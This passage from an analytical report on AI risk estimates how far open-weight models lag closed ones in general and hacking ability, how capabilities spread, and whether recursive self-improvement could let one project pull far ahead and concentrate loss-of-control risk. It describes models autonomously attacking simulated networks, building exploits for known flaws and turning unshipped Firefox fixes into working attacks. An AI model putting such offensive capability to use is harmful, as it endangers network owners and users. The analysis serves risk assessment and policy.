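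They also used *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs.

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. V4-Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, was five months behind on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leader in hacking even when it was new. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025, so the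 overall lag has shortened to four to seven months.

AISI treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them. When a run stalls, it is also hard to tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or failed to keep track of a long plan. The real gap may be slightly smaller than the measured one because the researchers made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' best performance.

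AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matches Opus 4.6 in hacking, again a lag of four months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in overall ability, a lag of six. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, instead measured how long a hacking task, timed by how long human experts need, a model can complete in half of its attempts. The firm estimated the open-weight lag at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The task length for leading models was also doubling about every 5.7 months, so open-weight models could manage tasks roughly half as long.

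Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the most recent estimate, from October 2026. On an index built only from hacking tests, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

| Measurement | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4, or 6 under the strict rule |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | 6 |
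| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

Epoch AI finds a longer lag in hacking than in general ability, while CAISI finds the reverse. They used different tests and, for hacking, different models, so their results don't establish whether hacking skills spread faster or slower than other skills. All the average lags fall between three and seven months.

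### Public tests make followers look closer

When a benchmark's questions are public, developers can train on them or on very similar ones, deliberately or by accident. Makers of open-weight models seem to do this more than others, so Epoch AI's four-month estimate may understate the real gap.

In 2026, researchers compared 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public, to measure how long open-weight models took to match closed ones. For every 5% step in a benchmark's score, they measured the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open-weight model doing so. The lag was four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones. Some of this difference may come from the testing itself. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies sometimes run open-weight models badly.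 Many of the older public scores also came from the developers themselves.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show a similar pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, the model scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Overtraining can't account for all of the difference between the two gaps, because the tests cover different work and scores on an old public test tend to bunch near the top. But the private test is probably the better guide to what a follower's model can do for real users and attackers, since they bring problems that no developer has trained on.

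It is also unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI found that it was narrowing in hacking. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using other groups' data, reports that the gap narrowed overall over two years, to between four and eight months. But the comparison of 17 benchmarks found the gap was smallest in January 2025 and had grown since.

### Kimi K3, and how much depends on the task

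Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together before that date. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. In ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw and has to build the most powerful attack it can.

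| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the attack could run any code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* is the source for the US models' ExploitBench score in the table and for GLM-5.2's count of attacks that could run any code on a target. Such attacks are the most serious result in the benchmark because they give the attacker control. The institutes switched off some of the US models' safeguards to measure the models' full capability, so ordinary users would have got less from them. The institutes could run only a few tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it, and they did not give a lag in months.

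Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, but it completed all 32 in one of its ten runs. If each run independently had a 10% chance of success, an attacker who made ten runs would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate could be well above or below 10%, though. A real network's owners might also notice the failed attempts, whereas The Last Ones has no defenders and contains an attack path that its builders planted.

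A month later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety and security controls. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own results, in which the model scored 84.5% on a test of detecting flaws, slightly above Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. If these figures are right, GLM-5.3 lagged little or not at all in finding flaws but clearly lagged in turning them into attacks. Averaging the two scores would hide this difference, which is what an analyst most needs to know.

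A model well behind the leaders can also be dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users, so anyone with the model could have attacked people who had no fix to install.

Meanwhile, closed models had advanced again. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a new simulated network, Zero Energy, with much stronger protection and no deliberately planted attack path. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, at median costs of $429 and $168 respectively, although no human defenders were watching and the testers had disabled the models' safeguards. Nobody can measure the lag for this capability until an open-weight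 model also succeeds.

Researchers can measure how long ago the leading developers had a model equal to today's best open-weight model, but analysts usually want to know how long the leaders' newest ability will take to spread. AISI makes the same reservation about its estimate of four to seven months, because the models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched all came before a large jump in April 2026. In a hypothetical example, followers matched five past jumps after four months each but still have not matched a sixth after nine months. The completed cases average four months, and including the unfinished one raises the average to at least 4.8 months.

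### How a capability gets from one project to another

Followers can catch up by several routes, and the route determines which factor in the chain of arrival, breach and catastrophe it changes.

*More efficient training* lets a follower reach an old result with fewer resources. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Its more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is about eleven times as high. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the ECI, compared with GPT-5's 150.0. Its estimated training compute was also below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a regulator who relied on compute alone would not have presumed that it posed systemic risk. A follower may not need a new large training run. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a blog post from a small firm, quotes Z.ai as saying that every gain over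 GLM-5.2 came from *post-training*, the stage in which a developer refines a model already trained on a large body of text.

*Published methods* save other developers from repeating failed experiments, but sometimes developers can reproduce a capability just from knowing that it is possible. OpenAI previewed o1, its first *reasoning model* (one that works through a problem at length before answering), in September 2024 and kept the details of its training secret. Four months later, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model and published the method and weights.

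*Staff who change employers* take knowledge that never appears in papers, such as which approaches failed. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. This route is hard to measure, and the new employer still needs the chips to use that knowledge.

*Distillation* means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers. In 2026 Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using outputs from Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, and of having access to advanced Nvidia chips subject to US export controls. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly at building cyberattacks. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking, so Fable's answers would contain little of it.

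The explanation is plausible, but the test results don't establish that Moonshot did this, because a company that spent little effort on hacking would get similar scores. GLM-5.3's much higher ExploitBench score, if Z.ai measured it fairly, suggests that a follower can acquire the missing skill through post-training within months. Filters on a leader's outputs may slow the spread of a dangerous capability, but an analyst shouldn't count on them to stop it.

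*Theft of model weights* removes the need for training. The thief has the leader's capability on the day of the theft, and benchmark results would not show that the capability had spread, because thieves have no reason to submit the model for testing.

*Open release* permanently gives the capability to everyone who has suitable hardware.

Cheaper training, published methods, departing staff and distillation all raise P(A), the chance of arrival, for other projects. Theft, however, is a breach at the project that built the model, so it belongs in that project's P(B | A). Misuse of a model with released weights likewise belongs in its developer's P(B | A). Also entering the thief or the downloader as a new project with its own chance of arrival would count the same danger twice.

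### Why cheaper training also helps the leaders

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that cheaper training doesn't necessarily let small projects catch up with large ones. Better chips and better algorithms have two effects. The *access effect* is that more developers can afford to train a model to a given level. The *performance effect* is that every developer, including the richest, gets a better model for the same money. The largest developers therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, even as older capabilities spread to smaller developers.

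Suppose the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year, a leader spends $1 billion on its best model, and a follower spends $100 million (invented figures). A capability that costs $1 billion today will cost $333 million in a year and $111 million in two, and the follower can afford it after about 2.1 years. By then the leader's $1 billion buys a model that would cost $10 billion today, so the follower has gained the old capability but still has only a tenth of the leader's resources.

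With budgets fixed, the lag from this effect alone is

lag in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

where R is the leader's budget divided by the follower's, and g is the factor by which costs fall each year. The measured lags are much shorter than the formula suggests. With g at 3, an elevenfold gap like the one between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 would take 2.2 years to close, and Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 in under six months. The estimate of GPT-5's compute may be badly off, and costs may fall faster than threefold. Still, cheaper training on its own is unlikely to explain a lag of a few months, which points to growing budgets and the other routes.

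The argument depends on the leaders being able to use the same improvements as everyone else. They usually can if researchers publish the improvements or the leaders made them themselves. But if a small project found a far more efficient method and kept it secret, it could overtake richer rivals, and developers would no longer discover capabilities in order of how much they spend.

The performance effect described by Pilz, Heim and Brown may keep the risk of losing control of AI concentrated among the largest developers, while the access effect keeps increasing the number of projects whose models could help with misuse.

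### What lag figures leave out

The dates in these measurements are release dates, and developers may have a model for months before they release it. The corrected lag is

true lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

If, hypothetically, the leader waits three months to release a finished model and the follower waits half a month, a four-month lag between releases means the follower built its model six and a half months later. Epoch AI points out that leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models, and that its index covers only models with enough public test results. The build date matters more than the release date for loss of control, which can begin inside the developer's own computers, but the release date is the one that matters for misuse by the public.

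The open-weight lag also leaves out closed models from other developers. Meta's Muse Spark, for example, scored 155.1 on the ECI in April 2026, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 had scored two months earlier. The lag between leading closed developers can be much shorter than the lag for open-weight models, and it affects whether one of those developers could pull far ahead.

A lag based on the best follower doesn't show how many other developers are close behind. Epoch AI's scores give some idea. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3 in April 2025. By February 2026, Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai had each released an open-weight model that scored between 145.6 and 146.7, within the margin of error of o3's score. Roughly the same level of ability had therefore spread to at least four more developers in ten months.

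A group can also have a model's weights without having enough compute to use them on a large scale. A single attack can be cheap. AISI estimates that one full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. At that rate, an attacker who wanted to run GLM-5.2 against 100,000 networks would need $4.6 million and access to many chips. The largest developers could run far more copies of the same model, so two groups with equally capable models can differ greatly in the harm they could do.

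Running an older model with more computing power can partly make up for its age. In the Lyptus Research study, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million *tokens* (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and 10.5 hours with ten million. At the study's doubling time of 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress. If open-weight models benefit similarly, a well-funded group with last year's model could match a poorer group with this year's. Smaller models also narrow the gap. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier's performance within a year.

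These lags were measured for general ability and hacking, so none applies directly to biological weapons, and AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities. To estimate when a model from a follower like the invented South could help with a biological attack, an analyst has to use a lag measured for another capability and give it a wide range. Four to ten months would cover most of the figures from public and private tests, but specialised biological models may not follow the general frontier at all.

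## Judging whether one project could pull far ahead

The lags measured so far are a few months, and any estimate of loss-of-control risk depends on whether they stay that short. If the leaders stay close together, several projects share the risk, but if one project could pull far ahead of the others, nearly all of the risk would lie with it.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether one project could pull far ahead in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. They disagreed in particular over whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, which was nicknamed "foom". The collected posts, with some later pieces, fill a book of more than 700 pages. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again live in June 2011, according to LessWrong's guide to the exchange, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

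Yudkowsky expects most of the progress to come from a few deep insights. In his view, a project that has them would build a system that is good at AI research, and the system would then improve itself, with each improvement making the next one quicker to find. He pointed to human evolution, in which brains only a few times larger than a chimpanzee's gave our species abilities that no other animal comes near. A handful of underlying abilities, such as learning from other people's culture, may account for most of that difference. An AI system that acquired them would get better at many tasks almost at once, and its owners could pull far ahead of rivals whose research was only slightly less advanced.

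Hanson expects a gradual takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his view with the development from mechanical gears to the steam engine to the railway, in which many people improved many technologies and each advance gave others a new starting point.

Robin Hanson's main evidence is how "lumpy" progress is in other fields, meaning how much of it comes from a few huge advances. One lucky project can jump ahead when progress is lumpy, but if it comes from thousands of small advances, no project is likely to make enough of them alone. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he cites research finding that most innovations are small, with an occasional bigger one, and says that progress isn't lumpy in any academic field when measured by how often researchers cite each paper. His 2019 Overcoming Bias post *How Lumpy AI Services?* applies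 this to AI and calls a sudden takeoff by one initially small system unlikely.

Citations are an imperfect measure of whether one project could pull far ahead. They reflect how useful researchers find each other's published work, so they miss methods that a developer keeps secret. A jump in ability also doesn't require a major new idea, because many small improvements could eventually enable a system to do research by itself.

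Yudkowsky has asked what could change Hanson's mind short of the world ending. Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that two very large advances in a row could, or unusually lumpy citations in recent AI research. In a 2017 exchange listed on LessWrong, they discussed AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself. Yudkowsky took it as evidence that a fairly simple design can achieve a lot, while Hanson doubted that success in one game reveals much about how complex a general system must be.

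The whole industry could speed up enormously without any one project leaving the rest behind. Hanson expects the second project to stay close to the first, because others soon copy whatever gave the leader its edge. Yudkowsky thinks the gap may look just as small for years, until one project's system becomes good enough at research to improve itself. After that, it should improve faster than others can copy it. A long run of close races therefore supports Hanson's view but is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's.

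### Turnover at the top of the index

GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then through June 2026. These models led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times.

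That wording suggests more turnover among developers than there was, because OpenAI often replaced its own model. Epoch AI has since published recalculated scores with the developer and release date of each record-setting model. These scores also show 17 changes of leading model by June 2026, but in eight of them one OpenAI model replaced another. In the other nine, the lead moved between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Counted by developer, the median completed stay in the lead was about 11 weeks. OpenAI led for 80% of the time between Claude 3 Opus's release and 9 June 2026, and its longest unbroken lead lasted seven months.

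The size of the gap matters too. The table uses the same scores to compare some of the new leaders with the best model any other developer had released by then.

| New leader | Date | Best rival | Gap in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 2.0 |
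| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 5.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 0.8 |

The smallest gaps mean little, because Epoch AI treats any increase as a change of leader and some of the differences are within the margin of error. Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro in only one of Epoch AI's two sets of scores. If Epoch AI counted only statistically significant changes, several leaders would have stayed on top moderately longer.

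Reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, are the closest thing in this record to one of Yudkowsky's deep insights. They gave OpenAI a lead of 7.5 points, equal to more than six months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. DeepSeek's R1 closed more than half of that gap within five weeks of o1's release, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within a point of o1 in February 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it at the end of March. This large advance spread to other developers in little more than three months, much as Hanson would expect.

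Progress in one small area of AI research also seems to come from many little things, as Hanson describes. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements made the training 33 times faster, an average of about 4.4% each. But a few of the improvements may have been much larger than average, and all of them were public.

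Newer rankings don't show any lab pulling far ahead either. According to the website Globaia, the ECI lead has passed from one lab to another 12 times since GPT-4, with the record score reaching 174. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks models, ranked OpenAI's newest release second on its own index.

AI's development has not fully matched either Hanson's or Yudkowsky's view. Hanson pictured many groups improving many technologies, which fits poorly with a field where a few companies each put their resources into one general model. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that deep learning became general faster and earlier than he had pictured when arguing against Hanson.

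This record, like the lag figures, omits unreleased models. GPT-5.5 Pro's 5.8-point lead in April 2026 would have taken about five months to close at the frontier's average pace, but Anthropic closed it in 47 days. One likely reason is that Anthropic already had a stronger model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and that selected partners had been using it before any public release. The index had no score for Mythos Preview, so OpenAI's real lead may have been much smaller than the published one, or nonexistent.

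### How AI speeds up AI research

Yudkowsky's argument depends on a feedback loop that economists have begun to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into links. Better algorithms let a developer train a more capable model with the same compute, and that model helps the developer's researchers find still better algorithms. But ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

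Each link has an *elasticity*, which is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. With compute and staff held fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from algorithms) > 1

Below 1, each round of improvement adds less than the one before and the acceleration fizzles out. At exactly 1, growth is exponential.

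Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They set the gain from algorithms at 6.5, so the ECI rises by 6.5 points when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. The middle term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra ECI point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

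Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in a survey for Mythos Preview, and 9% per point compounded over 16 points is about fourfold. The survey figure is probably too high, so the true average is probably even further below the threshold.

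But the gain per point could also have risen recently, which the average wouldn't show. If productivity doubled over the first 11 points and doubled again over the last five (an invented split), the recent gain would be about 15% per point, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain is increasing. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call this link the most uncertain in the model, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

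### When a three-month lead widens or closes

A simple model of two invented developers, East and West, connects this loop to the gap between first and second place. East passed West's present level three months ago. Both have fixed compute and staff. At West's present level, each moves at one ECI point a month. Every further point makes the next one 15% harder to get, in line with the threshold above, but also raises research productivity by a fraction p. If doubling research effort doubles the pace, then after n points

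speed = ((1 + p) / 1.15)ⁿ points a month

| Productivity gain per point | Gap now | Gap after 12 months | Lead after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 2.8 points | 1.7 points | 3 months |
| 15% | 3.0 points | 3.0 points | 3 months |
| 20% | 3.2 points | 7.1 points | 3 months |

The lead in months never changes, because West goes through the same steps as East three months later. But the loop widens the gap in ability. With a 20% gain per point, East ends the year more than twice as far ahead. The formula also has both developers reaching infinite ability within two years, so it isn't useful beyond the first year or so. Loss of control probably depends on the gap in ability, since a system has to outmatch its defenders. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that small differences in technical skill could turn into large differences in power.

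The lead will widen in months as well only if East has an advantage that West won't have when it reaches the same level. Suppose extra compute makes East 25% faster at every level. East then does in 9.6 months what takes West 12, so its lead grows from 3 months to 5.4 over the year, whatever the value of p. With a 20% gain per point, East would be 21 points ahead by then. If West had the extra compute instead, it would catch up after a year.

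A leader can gain this kind of advantage through revenue. Better models earn more money, which pays for more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is clearly already at work within individual companies. But a rival with richer backers or a larger share of the world's compute can outspend the leader and could overtake it.

Copying helps West catch up. Suppose West can also close 10% of the gap each month by hiring East's staff, reading its papers and imitating its released models. With a 20% gain per point, being one point behind slows West's own research by about 4%. When progress runs at one point a month, West loses about 0.04 points a month for each point of gap and regains 0.10 by copying, so the gap closes. At three points a month, it loses about 0.13 and the gap widens. The gap starts to widen when progress passes a little over two points a month, roughly twice the 14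 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since September 2024.

Two developers could therefore stay close for years, as Hanson expects, and then separate once progress sped up, as Yudkowsky expects, even if West copied as well as ever. Secrecy would make them separate sooner. If East kept its best models to itself and West could close only 5% of the gap a month, the gap would start to widen at about today's pace of progress. These results require a gain above 15% per point. At 9%, the gap in ability shrinks even without copying.

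### How strong the loop is now

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

The share of work Claude does also differs from the gain in speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic's best public model rose by about 7.5 ECI points over those months, so the gain would be about 4% per point, well short of 15%. This check is crude because Claude also speeds up work that people lead, and people have to spend time supervising the work Claude leads.

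Other measurements suggest that the loop is getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that internal coding agents' share of its research compute had grown a hundredfold in six months. They also cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that Mythos Preview's research decisions beat those of human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

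Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed to an OpenAI chart of how much its median researcher spent per day on coding agents. The figure rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. His best guess is that the jump in late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, OpenAI's researchers used the model for weeks before anyone outside the company could use it or learn from its answers, and that kind of head start slows copying.

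But agents have done less well once the easy gains are gone. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Cunningham and Shetty liken an agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up an already well-optimised version of the NanoGPT training run, and The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that human experts would achieve a speedup of about 4% for the same money.

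A shortage of compute could also weaken the loop. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. Some better algorithms also help only in larger training runs. If agents produce ideas faster than anyone can test them, making the agents more capable adds little, and the developers with the most chips gain the most from automated research. That would still concentrate the risk, but in a few very large companies rather than in the initially small system Hanson and Yudkowsky debated.

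A burst of acceleration could also end quickly. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of *kernels*, the low-level programs that run a model's arithmetic on a chip. If a kernel already uses half of a chip's capacity, an agent can at best double its efficiency. The first developer to automate such work would gain a temporary lead, and others could catch up by making the same improvements.

### Putting a runaway project into the estimate

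An analyst can estimate the probability that one project pulls far ahead. In an invented example, that probability is 15% over ten years. If it happens, that project carries 90% of the loss-of-control risk, and otherwise the leading project carries 30%. The leader's average share, weighted by probability, is 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.30, or 39%.

The simple average is right only if loss of control is equally likely in both futures. A sudden acceleration leaves less time to build safeguards, so loss of control may be more likely in the runaway case. If it is three times as likely, that case accounts for 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.85), or 35%, of the total risk, and the leader's expected share rises to about 51%.

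This share of the risk belongs to whichever project ends up in front, which may not be today's leader. If four projects were equally likely to end up in front and were otherwise alike, none of them could account for more than a quarter of the risk today, even if one was certain to pull far ahead. A regulator who wanted to act before that happened would have to watch all four.

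## Forecasting whether a given project will reach a dangerous capability

A regulator can't watch every project as closely as the few leading ones, so it has to decide which of the others deserve attention. That decision depends heavily on P(A), the chance that a project builds a system with the dangerous capability within the period. The 30% assigned earlier to the hypothetical project South was only a placeholder. An analyst can replace it with an estimate based on how often similar efforts succeed, whether the project can afford the compute, the trend across its past models, or forecasters' judgments.

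Consider another invented project, Delta, which is two years old and whose best model scores 145 on the ECI. Suppose that models can carry out a damaging cyberattack on their own once they score about 160, although real dangerous capabilities don't correspond so closely to a general score. We want to forecast whether Delta will build such a model within three years.

### Counting past attempts

A base rate is the share of similar attempts that succeeded. A technology that doesn't exist yet has no successes to count, but the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. Under this rule, after n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1 / (n + 2).

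Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this rule to AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He counted each year since 1956, when the field began, as a failed trial. With 64 failures, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

He rejected the result because the rule starts from a 50% chance of success on the very first trial. Applied in 1956 with one-year trials, it would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years. Changing only the length of a trial moves that figure to 83% for two-year trials and 99% for one-month trials.

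Davidson's replacement lets the analyst choose the starting point:

chance on the next trial = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance of success on the first trial, n is the number of failures so far, and v sets how slowly failures lower the estimate. Davidson prefers a v between 0.5 and 1. If v is 1, the chance of at least one success in the first N − 1 trials is 50%, which makes N easy to interpret.

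In "Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines", Tom Davidson estimated the chance that AGI would be developed in the first year of research by looking at comparable problems. Notable mathematical conjectures have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. For ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, he suggested a chance between 1 in 300 and 1 in 50. He considered all these arguments fairly weak and settled on about 1 in 300, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

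The definition of a trial still matters. Davidson's central estimate rose to 8% when he counted each 1% increase in total research effort as a trial, and to 15% when he counted each 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run. The second figure was higher mainly because compute was growing so fast that many more trials would fit into the same years. His overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1 to 18%. He deliberately left out evidence about how good AI systems already were, which makes up most of the available evidence by 2026.

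Davidson's figures are for the whole field, so an analyst who wants one for a single project has to pick a group of similar projects. If half of the projects like Delta reach the capability within nine years and v is 1, then N is 10. After two failed years, Delta's chance of reaching the capability is 1 in 12 for the next year and 3 in 14, or 21%, over the next three.

If the analyst counts large training runs instead, and Delta has done one and plans six more, the same N gives 38%. To keep the estimate from changing with what counts as a trial, the analyst should first set the chance of success over some period, such as the nine years, and then calculate the chance per trial from it.

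The choice of comparison group can change the answer far more. Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72 projects in 2020, and at least two of them (about 3%), OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are frontier developers today. The same two are among the four projects with the most staff, so the rate in that smaller group is 50%. Either group could be a reasonable comparison for a new laboratory with a few hundred employees.

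### Working out what the project can afford

A resource model splits P(A) into two parts:

P(A) = P(enough compute in time) × P(success | enough compute)

If another developer already has the capability, the compute used in its training run is a reasonable first estimate of the compute needed. Suppose a leader used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and better methods cut the requirement by a factor of three each year. Delta has 20,000 H100-equivalents. If each does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a 100-day run provides about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The requirement falls to that level after about 16 months, so Delta could make the attempt well within three years.

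All these inputs are invented, and in a real case each would be uncertain. Delta might lose its funding, or the requirement might fall more slowly than assumed. If the analyst puts the chance that Delta has enough compute in time at 70%, and the chance that it then succeeds at 60%, P(A) is 42%.

When nobody has the capability yet, estimates of how much compute it requires are largely guesswork. For AGI, Davidson considered biological comparisons such as the computation in a person's brain from birth to age 30 (roughly 10^24 FLOP) and in all animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution (roughly 10^41 FLOP). He didn't literally believe that either figure was the requirement. Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Kimi K2.5 is nearly six times the lower figure, so developers have already passed it.

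Even a much smaller error, such as a factor of 100 in the compute requirement, could lead an analyst to expect dozens of capable models when there will be hardly any, or the reverse. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts are that 81 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, 27 will exceed 10^27 and three will exceed 10^28.

Resource models also tend to overestimate well-resourced projects. xAI was among the largest users of compute at the end of 2025. Yet in November 2026, according to FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, xAI's best model scored 35.5 on Artificial Analysis' index, where tenth place required 55.3. Moonshot, which trains its models with far less compute, scored 46.5. A resource model based on chips alone would have ranked xAI above Moonshot.

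### Extending the project's own record

The scores of a project's past models reflect its staff and methods as well as its chips. An analyst can draw a line through those scores over time and extend it to see when it crosses the dangerous level.

For OpenAI, such a line would have given a forecast more than five points too low. Epoch AI gives o1, from December 2024, an ECI score of 142.7 and GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, a score of 150.5, which is a gain of 9.7 points a year. Extending that line to late April 2026 gives 155.7, but GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, scored 161.3. Starting the line at o1-mini, from September 2024, raises the forecast to 157.5, which is still below Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro. Part of the error may come from GPT-5 Pro's score, whose uncertainty range runs from 147 to 157.

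A new method can change how fast capabilities improve. The ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Extrapolating from a developer's older models would not have predicted the faster rise.

New laboratories have often released too few models to fit a trend line. Reflection AI, an American open-weight developer, had released only one by early November 2026. Thinking Machines, founded in 2025, had released more, but its large Inkling model scored no better than the small one.

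The scale can also change between models, so a model's score can fall without the model getting worse. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* reports that Inkling scored 41 on Artificial Analysis' index at release and about 25 after the index was revised. Reflection's model fell from 30 to 17.7 when version 5 of the index replaced the previous version.

### FutureSearch's forecasts for six new laboratories

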